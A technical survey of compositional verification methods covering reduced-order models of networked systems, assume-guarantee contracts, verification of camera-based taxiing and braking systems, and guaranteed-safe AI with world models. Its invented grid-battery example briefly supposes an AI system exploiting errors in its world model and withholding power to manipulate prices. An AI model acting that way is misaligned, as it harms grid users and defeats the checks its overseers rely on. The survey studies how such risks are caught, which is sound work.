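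Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Model Order Reduction for Inverter-Based Power Systems with Stability and Accuracy*, fitted small models separately to the frequency responses of two regional power grids. Both models were stable, but connecting them to the rest of the network produced an unstable system, although the real network was stable. The fits had a tolerance of about 10% and covered only frequencies up to 100 radians per second. A more careful fit might have avoided the problem, but the fitting procedure would not have guaranteed it.

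### Structured Gramians

Another option is to keep the components separate but use the whole network to decide which states to delete from each. Sandberg and Murray, in *Model Reduction of Interconnected Linear Systems Using Structured Gramians*, do this by looking for matrices $P$ and $Q$ that satisfy the Lyapunov inequalities of the complete network and are block diagonal, with one block per component. Each component then has its own balanced coordinates and its own singular values $\sigma_{k,i}$. If component $k$ keeps $r_k$ states, the error of the whole network satisfies

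$$\|G - \hat G\|_{\mathcal H_\infty} \le 2\sum_k \sum_{i > r_k} \sigma_{k,i}.$$

This is the Enns-Glover formula again, and it already accounts for the loops.

Many stable networks have no such matrices. A block-diagonal $Q$ describes an energy that is a sum of component energies, and this sum must decrease along every trajectory when there is no input. In Sandberg and Murray's example, a spring connects two elastic masses with 8 and 10 states, and the matrices do not exist once the spring constant reaches 1. Using the diagonal blocks of the ordinary Gramians instead often gives good reduced models, but there is no error bound and the reduced model can be unstable.

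Sandberg and Murray therefore replace the network with one that has no feedback between the components and weights each component's error by how strongly the original network would amplify it. Structured Gramians always exist for this substitute if the components and the external connections are stable. If twice the sum of the deleted singular values is less than 1, the reduced network is guaranteed to be stable, because the errors are too small to destabilise the original loop.

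The accuracy guarantee is weaker. The error is at most $(2 + o(1))$ times the sum of the deleted singular values, where $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as the sum goes to zero. The theorem gives no value for this term, so the algorithm measures the error of the reduced network and restores states until the error is small enough. The method also needs the equations of every component in one optimisation problem. *Online Model Order Reduction of Linear Systems via (γ,δ)-Similarity* (2025) similarly criticises structure-preserving methods in general for either lacking error bounds or working only in restrictive settings.

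### From a system requirement to component requirements

Teams that build components in parallel need to know how accurate each reduced model has to be. Janssen, Besselink and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Model Reduction of Interconnected Systems*, calculate this from the accuracy required of the whole network. For a single component with one input and one output, the calculation fits on one line. At a given frequency, let $E$ be the component's reduction error and let three numbers describe the original network:

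- $n_{12}$ is the gain from the external input to the component's input.
- $n_{21}$ is the gain from an error at the component's output to the network's output.
- $n_{11}$ is the gain from an error at the component's output back to its own input.

The network's error is then

$$E_c = \frac{n_{21}\,E\,n_{12}}{1 - n_{11}E}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |E| \le \frac{\eta}{|n_{12}n_{21}| + \eta\,|n_{11}|} \;\text{ ensures }\; |E_c| \le \eta .$$

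Suppose the component has a gain of 1 and receives 0.9 times its own output as feedback. Then $n_{12} = n_{21} = 10$, $n_{11} = 9$, and the loop has a gain of 10. Keeping the loop's error within 1% of its gain means $\eta = 0.1$, which requires $|E| \le 0.00099$, or about 0.1% of the component's gain. The component can be less accurate at frequencies where the loop amplifies less.

This calculation treats only the errors as unknown. The numbers $n_{ij}$ include the signs and phase shifts of the real network, so the product of the components' own gains may exceed one. The calculation can therefore handle the stable pair with $a = 1$ and $b = -1$. However, someone must first collect the frequency responses of all components, though not their internal equations.

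With several components, the condition becomes a matrix inequality at each frequency. A solver looks for the loosest tolerances that satisfy it, and each team can then use any reduction method that meets its own tolerance. The tolerance can be validly divided among the components in many ways, and Janssen and colleagues describe finding the best division as an open problem. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Modular Model Reduction of Interconnected Systems* (2022), also covers the opposite direction, from known component errors to the accuracy of the network.

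Janssen and colleagues tested the method on three beams joined by springs, with a force on the second beam and a measurement on the third. At each frequency, they allowed an error of 10% of the response or a small fixed amount, whichever was larger. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to the power network. They kept a small study area in full detail and allowed an error of 25% plus a small constant.

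| Network | Components, original | Components, reduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three beams | 200, 84, 120 | 19, 17, 15 | 404 → 51 |
| Power network | 34, 367, 904 | 34, 61, 48 | 1,305 → 143 |

For one of the two regional grids in the power network, the reduction used only frequency measurements, as might be necessary when a manufacturer keeps its equations secret. Reduction cut the time needed to simulate one second of the linearised network from 5.78 seconds to 0.13.

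Zhang and colleagues also reduced both regional grids with each of three techniques in turn. The components' errors were between 48% and 93% of their permitted limits, while the network's error was only 2% to 7% of its own limit. The component tolerances were therefore much stricter than necessary, and smaller models would probably have been accurate enough.

These guarantees have two gaps for a safety proof. Both groups checked the condition at 1,000 frequencies, so they could have missed a narrow resonance between two of those frequencies. The guarantees also bound the $\mathcal H_\infty$ error, not the peak error. As shown earlier, the peak error per unit of input is at most twice the sum of the error model's singular values, each of which is at most the $\mathcal H_\infty$ error. With ordinary balanced truncation of both regional grids, the power network's error model has 1,474 states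 and an $\mathcal H_\infty$ error of 0.0061, so the peak error is only guaranteed to be below 18 per unit of input. To get a useful number, a verifier would have to integrate the error model's impulse response, which involves the whole network again.

The method must also remain computationally manageable as the components' surroundings grow. Poort, Janssen and colleagues (2024) connect each component to a small approximation of its surroundings while deciding which states to delete. In a model of a lithography machine, they reduced the surroundings by more than 80% without significant loss of accuracy.

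### Composing simulation functions

Simulation functions bound the peak error directly, and Matthias Rungger and Majid Zamani showed how to assemble one for a network from one per component. Let $w_i$ be the signal that component $i$ receives from its neighbours, and $\hat w_i$ the corresponding signal in the reduced network. The local function $S_i$ is at least $\alpha_i|y_i - \hat y_i|^2$, and a tracking rule ensures that

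$$\dot S_i \le -\kappa_i S_i + \rho_i|\hat u_i|^2 + c_i|w_i - \hat w_i|^2 .$$

The last term is new compared with a single system and accounts for the neighbours' errors. If two components receive each other's outputs, then $|w_1 - \hat w_1|^2 \le S_2/\alpha_2$, and likewise for component 2. A weighted sum $p_1S_1 + p_2S_2$ is then a simulation function for the whole network if

$$\frac{c_1}{\alpha_2}\cdot\frac{c_2}{\alpha_1} < \kappa_1\kappa_2 .$$

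Like the small-gain condition for contracts, this one ignores signs. Rungger and Zamani illustrated the method on a network of four linear components and used the reduced network to design a controller for a temporal logic requirement.

Zamani and Murat Arcak replaced the last term with a supply rate, a quadratic expression in the input difference $\Delta w_i = w_i - \hat w_i$ and the output difference $\Delta y_i = y_i - \hat y_i$. A simple example is the product $\Delta w_i\,\Delta y_i$. The local functions add up to one for the network if the weighted sum of the supply rates is never positive once the connections are substituted. As with Lyapunov functions, opposite couplings of equal strength then cancel. If neighbours pull each other together, as heat flow does in the ring of rooms, then

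$$\sum_i \Delta w_i\,\Delta y_i = -\alpha \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (\Delta y_i - \Delta y_j)^2 \le 0 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the coupling and each pair of neighbours counts once. This holds for any number of rooms and any positive $\alpha$. Zamani and Arcak's own example, a network of linear components, likewise needs no condition on the number of components or their gains.

With $N$ components, the bound on each output error can still be $\sqrt N$ times what the component's own local function would give, as with summed Lyapunov functions. The earlier bound $\varepsilon/(1-g)$ does not grow with $N$, but it requires the gains into each component to add up to less than one.

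The reduced components also need to stay passive, because the proof relies on this property. A passive component never releases more energy than it has received and stored, and a network of suitably connected passive components is also passive. Balanced truncation does not preserve passivity in general. The method in *balancing based reduction for interconnected passive systems* (2024) preserves it for each component and for the network, and uses the dynamics of the whole network to choose what to delete. Its benchmark is a mechanical structure with about 2,000 states.

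### Components that switch

The incremental gain of a hybrid component is often infinite. Two temperature signals that differ by 0.001 °C can lie on opposite sides of a thermostat's threshold, so one turns the heater on and the other does not. The loop formula then gives no bound, no matter how accurate the reduced models are.

A verifier does not need incremental gains if it uses each reduced-order model only to prove its own component's contract. It computes the reduced component's outputs for every input that meets the assumption, enlarges them by the local error, and checks them against the guarantee. If the enlarged outputs meet the guarantee, the original component satisfies the contract, and the verifier can combine the contracts using the usual rules for circular reasoning.

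In the linear example with $g = 0.9$, the limit $r$ on each output must satisfy $r \ge 1.01\,(0.9r + 1)$. The smallest solution is 11.1, which equals the reduced network's limit of 10 plus the loop error of 1.1, so the contracts give the same limit as the loop formula here. They still work when a component switches, provided its local error bound accounts for early, late and missed switches, but they do not show that the reduced network's trajectory stays close to the real one. A requirement about when two heaters turn on relative to each other would need contracts that also describe timing.

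## Systems with learned perception or control

The contracts so far describe physical quantities, such as a temperature or the distance to another car, but a neural network that processes camera images takes pixel values as input. TaxiNet is the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aeroplanes along taxiways. It estimates the aeroplane's distance from the centre line and its heading angle from colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image.

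A verifier has no complete specification to check the network against, because nobody can write down which of all possible images show an aeroplane two metres left of the line. The same position looks different in rain or in low sun. For a single image, an engineer can measure the aeroplane's true position and compare it with the network's output. Researchers estimate the network's error rate from labelled images, assume an error bound, or leave the network unverified and monitor its outputs while the system runs.

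### Replacing the camera with probabilities

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced TaxiNet and its camera with a table of probabilities. They divided the aeroplane's position into five classes and its heading into three, then calculated the probabilities by running the network on 11,108 labelled images and counting its mistakes. Of 7,035 images with a straight heading, the network classified 4,748 as straight (probability 0.675), 2,139 as turned left (0.304) and 148 as turned right (0.021).

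Combining this table with small discrete models of the controller and the aeroplane gives a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability that the aeroplane strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the chain does not depend on how many parameters the network has.

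An aeroplane that starts straight on the centre line turns right in the first step with a probability of 0.27, usually because the network reports that it has turned left. It is then to the right of the line and heading right. In the second step, the controller turns it right again with a probability of 0.037, which takes it past the heading limit. The chance of passing the limit in the first two steps is therefore 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

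This calculation assumes that the second mistake is independent of the first. Consecutive images usually share lighting, so a shadow that causes one misreading may also cause the next. With the same error rates, the probability of two mistaken right turns could then be as high as 3.7%. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis requires independent, representative images from a distribution that does not change in operation. They also computed confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but only for a horizon of four, because longer horizons exceeded their two-hour limit.

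Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but 54% of dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition and analysed 40 time steps, where the lighting could change after the first 20. The table gives the worst-case probability that the aeroplane strays too far from the centre line, given a probability of at least 0.9 that it starts straight on the line.

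| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn at random at every step | 0.307 |

The last row shows the result of pooling all images in one table. This result is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one.

Watson and colleagues also have a rule for lighting that changes in an unknown order. Suppose that a condition $\varphi$ on the probabilities of the starting states limits the chance of failure in any scenario to $\varepsilon$, and that $\varphi$ holds again for the runs that survive. Then $k$ scenarios in any order fail with a probability of at most

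$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k .$$

The paper's small example has two states, from which a scenario fails with probability 0.2 and 0.1, and $\varphi$ limits the probability of each state to 0.7. The chance of failure is then at most $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.17$ (the paper gives 0.15, which is too low), so the probability that at least one of three scenarios fails is at most 0.43. The rule does not assume that failures in different scenarios are independent, because $\varepsilon$ applies whatever happened before. But within a scenario, the chain still draws each perception error independently.

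### A monitor that works with any network

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) treat the network as a component that may output anything, so their safety proof doesn't use error rates. They compute the weakest assumption under which the controller and the aeroplane stay within the two limits. The models are small enough for them to compute it directly, by working backwards from the unsafe states, without L*.

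The assumption shows which of the network's mistakes are harmless. Suppose the aeroplane is at least 2.7 metres right of the line and heading right by more than about 12 degrees. In a model with three position classes and three heading classes, the network has nine possible outputs. Three of them are safe because they make the controller turn left, although only one of the three is correct. Boeing uses such conditions to help write requirements for the network.

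Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the real camera and network satisfy the assumption, so they use the assumption as a run-time monitor that stops the system at the first forbidden output. The monitor has no access to the aeroplane's true position, so they compute an assumption about the network's outputs alone. This assumption has 7 states for three position classes and 301 states for 101 classes, and the larger version took 82 seconds to compute. They used PRISM to confirm that the model with the monitor never exceeds either limit.

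The proof holds for any network, but it depends heavily on the model of the aeroplane. The assumption has one state for each combination of position and heading that the modelled aeroplane can reach. In the model, the starting position is known and every command has one possible effect, so the monitor can compute the true position from the commands alone. A real aeroplane slips on wet ground and drifts in the wind, after which the computed position is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. If the model included disturbances, the assumption would have to be stricter, and an assumption about the network's outputs alone might not be enough.

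The monitor also stops the system often. With the paper's error rates and three position classes, the probability that it does so within the first two steps is about 8%. Over longer runs, this probability approaches 1 for both networks tested, though more slowly for the more accurate one. The model doesn't cover what happens after the monitor stops the system, so an engineer has to show separately that the aeroplane is then safe. Braking may be enough on a taxiway, but an aeroplane in flight would need a backup controller.

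### ScenicProver

In many systems, an engineer can prove some components correct but can only test others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines evidence from proofs and tests. The tool builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes and running them in a simulator. An engineer divides the system into components with declared inputs and outputs, and writes their contracts in a temporal logic for finite runs. One contract requires the next command to be full braking whenever the measured distance is below a threshold.

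Each piece of evidence consists of a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a contract holds, and a confidence $c$ that this bound is correct. The engineer can supply three kinds:

- A proof that the Lean 4 proof checker accepts gives $p = 1$.
- Simulated test runs give a bound from the exact binomial formula. If all $n$ runs pass, it is $p = (1-c)^{1/n}$.
- An assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification, gives whatever values the engineer enters.

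If two contracts hold with probabilities at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold with probability at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$.

The main case study is an automatic emergency brake whose controller uses the median reading of three distance sensors. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so is the median. A Lean proof of this fact covers about 35% of the scenes, and the tool uses its whole testing budget on the rest.

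After eight hours of simulation, the combined evidence indicated that perception was accurate in at least 95.59% of runs. Vin and colleagues also assume that the brakes work as specified in at least 99% of runs. These figures give a lower bound of $0.9559 + 0.99 - 1 = 94.59\%$ on the probability that the car keeps its distance, with 99.8% confidence. Testing perception without the sensor guarantees gave 91.55% in the same time, a figure the combined method passed within 15 minutes.

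Vin and colleagues describe the 91.55% as the result of testing the whole system, but those tests checked whether perception was accurate at every instant, not whether the car kept its distance. This weakens the comparison, because a car can keep its distance despite a brief misreading. Testing that requirement directly might therefore have given a higher bound than either method.

The published test counts are also inconsistent. In the tests without the sensor guarantees, perception was accurate in only 93.88% of 3,594 runs of the same scenario. That is below the 95.59% that the combined evidence supposedly guarantees, and the gap is too large to be chance. Perhaps the simulated sensors have larger errors than assumed in some scenes that the tool did not test, or the two series of tests differed in some other way. The 94.59% is doubtful until someone explains the difference.

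The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in simulated wind. Its baseline is fairer because it tests the whole drone. The drone must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and must approach them when it is far away. Assumptions about the position sensors and about how closely the drone follows commands cover 53% of the scenes. The baseline had no failures in 1,752 runs, which gives a bound of 99.61% at 99.9% confidence. The combined method had no failures in 1,738 simulated runs and counted another 1,980 scenes as passes because of the proof, which raised the bound to 99.81%. The Lean proofs for the emergency brake took significant time to write by hand, but Claude Code, an AI programming tool, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes.

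Both results depend on the chosen distribution of scenes, the simulator and the assumed sensor errors. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the simulated system. The emergency brake also contains no trained network, because its "camera" returns the true distance plus random noise.

They expect the method to save work when a component changes, since only that component needs new evidence. This is true of proofs that cover every possible run, but not always of test results. Their rule combines probabilities over a single distribution of runs, which depends on every component in the loop. For example, a new controller that brakes later would bring the car closer to other cars, where the camera may be more or less accurate than in the original tests.

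### How failure probabilities add up

Suppose a system has 100 components and each violates its contract with a probability of at most 0.001. The probability that at least one does so is at most the sum of these bounds, 0.1. This union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. Assuming independence would lower the bound only slightly, to $1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$.

Independence matters far more for backups. If two cameras each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the system fails only when both do, multiplying the probabilities gives one in a million. But if the same fog blinds both cameras, the real figure could be one in a thousand. An engineer who multiplies the probabilities therefore has to argue that the cameras have no common cause of failure.

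If each of the 100 bounds is correct with 99.9% confidence, the union bound gives at least 90% confidence that all of them are correct. ScenicProver instead multiplies the confidence levels, which gives 90.5% but assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. The tool also lets one test run count as evidence for several contracts, which can violate this assumption. Using the union bound would remove the need for independence and lower the confidence only from 90.5% to 90%.

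Splitting a system into components can greatly increase the number of test runs needed. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a whole system fails with a probability of at most 0.001 takes 6,905 runs without a failure. If the same conclusion is drawn from 100 components, using the union bound with equal shares, each component must be shown to fail with a probability of at most 0.00001, with 99.999% confidence. This takes about 1.15 million failure-free runs per component. Splitting therefore saves effort only if proofs or reliable specifications replace most of the tests, or if testing a component takes far less effort than testing the system.

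### Learned controllers with certificates

A learned controller is easier to verify than a camera network if it receives the exact state and the system's equations are known. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, train neural controllers for systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), \omega_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the controller and $\omega_t$ is a random disturbance, drawn independently at each step. They divide a long task into a graph of shorter ones, each of which is to reach a target region while avoiding unsafe states. For each short task, the program learns a controller together with a certificate $V$, a function of the state with these properties:

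- $V$ is never negative, and it is at most 1 wherever the task can start.
- In every unsafe state, $V$ is at least $\lambda$, a number greater than 1.
- Until the system reaches the target, the expected value of $V$ falls by at least a fixed amount at each step, as long as $V \le \lambda$.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) used certificates of this kind for single tasks. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 or less and does not grow on average reaches $\lambda$ with probability at most $1/\lambda$. The steady decrease also prevents the system from running forever without reaching the target. The controller therefore succeeds with probability at least $1 - 1/\lambda$.

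Long tasks need a tighter bound because the failure probabilities allowed for each subtask add up. Žikelić and colleagues tighten it by showing that $V$ also shrinks on average by a factor $\gamma < 1$ at each step. If $V$ takes at least $N$ steps to rise from 1 to $\lambda$, the probability of failure is at most $\gamma^N/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $N = 50$, this lowers the bound from 0.1 to 0.061. For five such tasks in a row, the bound falls from 0.41 to 0.27. Multiplying the five success probabilities is valid because each certificate covers every state in which the previous task can end.

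Žikelić and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with nine rooms and random disturbances. It learned controllers with formal guarantees for complex tasks, and the experiments showed that these tasks had to be divided into shorter ones. The guarantees cover unlimited time but depend on the equations and on the distribution of the disturbances. If a camera supplied the state, the proof would also need a bound on the camera's error.

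### From network outputs to symbols

Requirements such as "do not hit a pedestrian" refer to objects, while a neural network that processes camera images works with pixels. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for robots and similar systems, treats the lack of suitable descriptions between these two levels as a basic obstacle to verification. It proposes structured scene descriptions, such as lists of objects and their relations, that also record what is uncertain.

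Converting a scene into symbols can introduce errors. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) give examples in which the description omits a pedestrian or presents an uncertain relation as a definite fact. A planner's proof may then be correct for the described scene but irrelevant to the real one, even though every message had the right format. They propose that each symbol should carry its uncertainty, its origin and the conditions under which it is valid. The open problems they list include how to prove that the conversion preserves the properties on which later proofs rely, and how to track uncertainty through several components.

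## Verifying a modular world model piece by piece

The rooms, the convoy and the taxiing aeroplane all had models that an engineer could write by hand. Some researchers want similar proofs for AI systems that act in much larger surroundings, such as a power grid or a supply chain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches that they call guaranteed-safe AI. All of them have three parts:

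- The world model is a formal model of how the AI system's environment responds to its actions.
- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

The AI system itself can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its proposed actions one at a time.

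Any such guarantee is relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this by assuming that the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A policy proved safe for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year, so even if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety for a whole year is only 90%. The value of $\epsilon$ has to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof.

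Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to over-approximate reality where possible. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide, from black-box simulators, through models fully audited by human experts, to models proven to be sound abstractions of physics. One system can mix these levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. They also recommend proving a large system safe by splitting the proof into obligations on its components, and the world model could be verified the same way.

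### Certificates for boxes and wires

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work out the algebra for this. Their basic component is a Moore machine, which has a state $s$, an update rule $u$ that computes the next state from the current state and the input $i$, and an output $v(s)$ that depends on the state alone. Its certificate consists of a set of safe states $\varphi$, an assumption $\alpha$ and a guarantee $\gamma$ that satisfy

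$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s)).$$

In words, a safe state stays safe if the input meets the assumption, and every safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee.

The wiring diagram, which shows how the machines connect, has a certificate of its own. It requires two implications:

- The guarantees of the machines, together with the assumption about outside inputs, imply the assumption of every machine.
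- The guarantees of the machines imply the guarantee of the whole system.

The COMP rule states that if every machine and the wiring diagram have certificates, so does the composed system.

Suppose the first of two boxes is a power converter whose output $s$, in megawatts (MW), moves halfway towards the commanded power $a$ at each step, so $s' = 0.5s + 0.5a$. The second is a transformer whose temperature above the outdoor temperature, $\theta$, follows $\theta' = 0.8\,\theta + 0.1s^2$. If commands stay within ±10 MW, so does the converter's output. If the transformer receives at most 10 MW and starts between 0 and 50 degrees, its next temperature is at most $0.8 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 100 = 50$. The wiring certificate only has to confirm that the converter's guarantee matches the transformer's assumption and that the outside commands stay within ±10 MW. COMP then gives a certificate for the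 pair, which guarantees that the transformer never exceeds 50 degrees if commands stay within ±10 MW.

The rule also covers loops. Suppose the command now depends on the temperature, with $a = 10 - 0.1\,\theta$. Temperatures from 0 to 50 give commands from 10 down to 5 MW, so the transformer's guarantee implies the converter's assumption. This circular argument is sound because a Moore machine's output cannot depend on its current input, which provides the one-step delay that such arguments need.

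A second rule, SUBST, transfers a proof from a coarse model to a detailed one. It requires a map $\sigma$ from detailed states to coarse states that matches the two models step by step. If the coarse model stays in its safe set $\varphi$, the detailed one stays among the states that $\sigma$ maps into $\varphi$. In the ring of rooms with the heaters off, the average temperature is an exact coarse model because heat that leaves one room enters another. A proof that the average stays above 10 °C therefore holds for the full ring, but it does not show that any particular room stays above 10 °C.

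Most reduced-order models have an output error, so SUBST does not apply to them directly. An engineer would first have to add the error bound to the coarse model, for example as a disturbance, or extend SUBST to cover approximate maps such as simulation functions.

### Lyapunov functions with slack

For differential equations, Capucci and Myers replace the yes-or-no conditions with inequalities between numbers. Each component has a Lyapunov function $V$, and in the simplest case the certificate is

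$$\dot V \le -V + \alpha(a), \qquad \gamma(v(x)) \le V(x),$$

where $\alpha$ now measures the size of the input $a$ and $\gamma$ the size of the output. When components are connected, their functions add up. The wiring certificate includes a function $\kappa$, called the slack, which records how much of the decay the connections use up.

Take a chain of two components, $\dot x_1 = -x_1 + a$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_2 + 10x_1$. With $V_1 = x_1^2$ and $V_2 = p\,x_2^2$,

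$$\dot V_1 \le -V_1 + a^2, \qquad \dot V_2 \le -V_2 + 100\,p\,x_1^2 .$$

The last term is at most $100\,p\,V_1$, so the slack is $\kappa(V) = 100\,p\,V$, and the sum $V = V_1 + V_2$ satisfies $\dot V \le -V + \kappa(V) + a^2$. Some decay remains only if $100p < 1$, so the check fails with $p = 1$ even though the chain is stable. With $p = 0.005$ the slack is $0.5\,V$. If both variables start at zero and $|a| \le 1$, then $V$ never exceeds 2, which gives $|x_2| \le 20$, twice the real limit of 10.

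The factor $p$ plays the same role as the weights in the earlier sums of Lyapunov functions, and someone still has to choose it. (Capucci and Myers print the first component's assumption in the matching condition of their example, where the proof needs the second's.) Slack also accumulates when engineers nest diagrams inside larger ones. Four levels that each use $0.3\,V$ need $1.2\,V$ in total, which is more than the available decay. A team that certifies one part of a large model therefore needs to know how much slack the other parts will use.

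Capucci and Myers prove that their rules are sound for several kinds of system, but they leave practical implementations to future work. They also plan to extend the rules from safe sets of states to requirements about whole runs, such as "every request eventually gets an answer".

### Splitting one model into transducers

These rules start from components, but a world model that a program has learned from data may be a single block. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, study how to split such a model into transducers. A transducer is an input-output machine with memory, described by the probabilities

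$$\Pr(\text{output } y,\ \text{next memory } r' \mid \text{input } x,\ \text{memory } r).$$

Their simplest example is an agent that moves up, down, left or right on a grid. One transducer tracks its horizontal position, a second tracks its vertical position, and a third receives both positions and computes the reward. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a single model must track 10,000 positions, while the two position transducers track 100 each.

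To find such modules automatically, Boyd and colleagues define intransducibility, which measures how much information the past adds about a candidate module's future outputs and memory once its current memory and its inputs from now on are known. It is zero exactly when the candidate is a valid transducer. Their algorithm looks for the smallest set of variables that passes this test while the remaining variables pass a similar one. It separates that set as a module and repeats the search on the rest.

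They apply the method by hand to an imagined Mars rover. They first separate the camera image and the rover's position, because heating, weather and battery charge don't affect which terrain the camera sees. The battery and the internal temperature form one module that the algorithm cannot split, because the heater drains the battery and the battery's efficiency depends on the temperature. Weather becomes a module with no inputs.

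The search could be slow, because the rover's seven observed and four hidden variables allow 2,032 possible choices for the first module. Each test also needs probabilities over long histories, which Boyd and colleagues acknowledge can be intractable. They had not yet tried the method on trained world models.

Their results cover only feedforward networks, in which outputs never influence later inputs. An agent and its environment form a loop, because the agent observes the result of one action before choosing the next. The version of the test that uses only observed variables checks whether past outputs help predict future inputs once past inputs are known, and the loop can cause a false violation. Suppose the grid is slippery and the agent corrects its course after every slip. Its later moves then reveal the earlier slips, so the test reports a violation although the grid works normally.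 An experimenter could avoid this by fixing the moves in advance, but might then miss situations that only a reacting agent creates.

### An AI that dispatches a grid battery

An invented example shows how piece-by-piece verification could work. A town of 20,000 homes gets its power through one line that can carry 100 MW. An AI system decides when to charge and discharge a battery that can deliver 30 MW and store 60 megawatt-hours (MWh). The line must never overload.

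| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | none | −5 to 35 °C, solar output of 0 to 40 MW |
| Demand | −5 to 35 °C | demand of 40 to 90 MW |
| AI with limiter | none | battery charges or discharges at 10 MW or less |
| Market | battery buys or sells 10 MW or less | price of at least €30 per MWh |
| Network | solar output, demand and battery power in the ranges above | line carries 100 MW or less |

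The limiter reduces any command above 10 MW to 10 MW, so nobody has to analyse the AI system. At worst, demand is 90 MW, there is no sun, and the battery charges at 10 MW, so the line carries 100 MW. Every assumption follows from another module's guarantee. If a meteorologist replaces the weather module with a better one that gives the same guarantee, the other four certificates remain valid.

### What the certificates can miss

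Power lines can carry less power in hot weather because the air cools them less. Suppose this line's limit falls to 88 MW at 35 °C. On a hot evening without sun, air conditioning alone can push demand to 90 MW. All five certificates still pass, because a wiring certificate checks only the wires in the diagram, and the diagram has no wire from the weather to the line's limit. Once an engineer adds that wire, the problem is easy to fix. On hot evenings, the limiter must prevent the battery from charging and make it supply at least 2 MW.

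A coupling is harder to find if it appears only when the AI system acts in a new way. Suppose the price never falls below €40 without the battery, and each megawatt the battery sells lowers it by €1. The town also has 5,000 electric cars that start charging when the price drops below €20 and continue until they are full. As long as the battery sells at most 10 MW, the price stays above €20, so it never triggers the charging.

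Now the owner raises the limit to 30 MW. The AI system sells at full power, the price falls to €10, and the cars add 35 MW, which can bring demand to 125 MW. For two hours the battery supplies 30 MW, which keeps the line at 95 MW. Then the battery is empty, and the line carries 125 MW until the cars are full.

The certificates would catch this if the demand module's assumption were "price of at least €20", because the market module no longer guarantees that price when the battery sells 30 MW. But the old data contain no sign of the chargers' reaction. Intransducibility wouldn't reveal the reaction either, since it depends on the probabilities of recorded behaviour. An AI system that searches for profitable actions may also favour situations where the market module is wrong, if the module's errors make actions there look profitable.

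People are the hardest part to bound. If the average home uses 3 kilowatts (kW) and homes vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 kW, the town's total has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 MW. But if a storm warning leads every household to use 2 kW more at the same time, the total rises by 40 MW. Only a physical limit holds whatever people do. If each home's main fuse allows 14 kW, demand cannot exceed 280 MW. This bound is sound, but no battery controller could keep the line safe at every level of demand it allows.

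Some harms appear only in the whole system. Suppose 50 towns have the same AI system, and a change in the national price makes every town's battery switch from charging at 10 MW to discharging at 10 MW. Each town's line is safe, but the national grid has to absorb a sudden change of 1,000 MW. If its reserves cover 600 MW, the towns need another contract that limits each battery's sudden changes to 12 MW. The limit can be divided among the towns because the total change is the sum of their individual changes.

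Price manipulation is harder to check module by module. To decide whether an AI system held back power to raise the price, an investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This comparison requires two runs of the whole model, but each contract above describes what one module does in a single run.

### Bounds, monitors and backup controllers

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs will not provide strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers formally verified that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, and the proof covered none of the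 rest. He adds that the most serious AI threats involve people, whom nobody can model precisely, and that complete data on the starting conditions will not be available.

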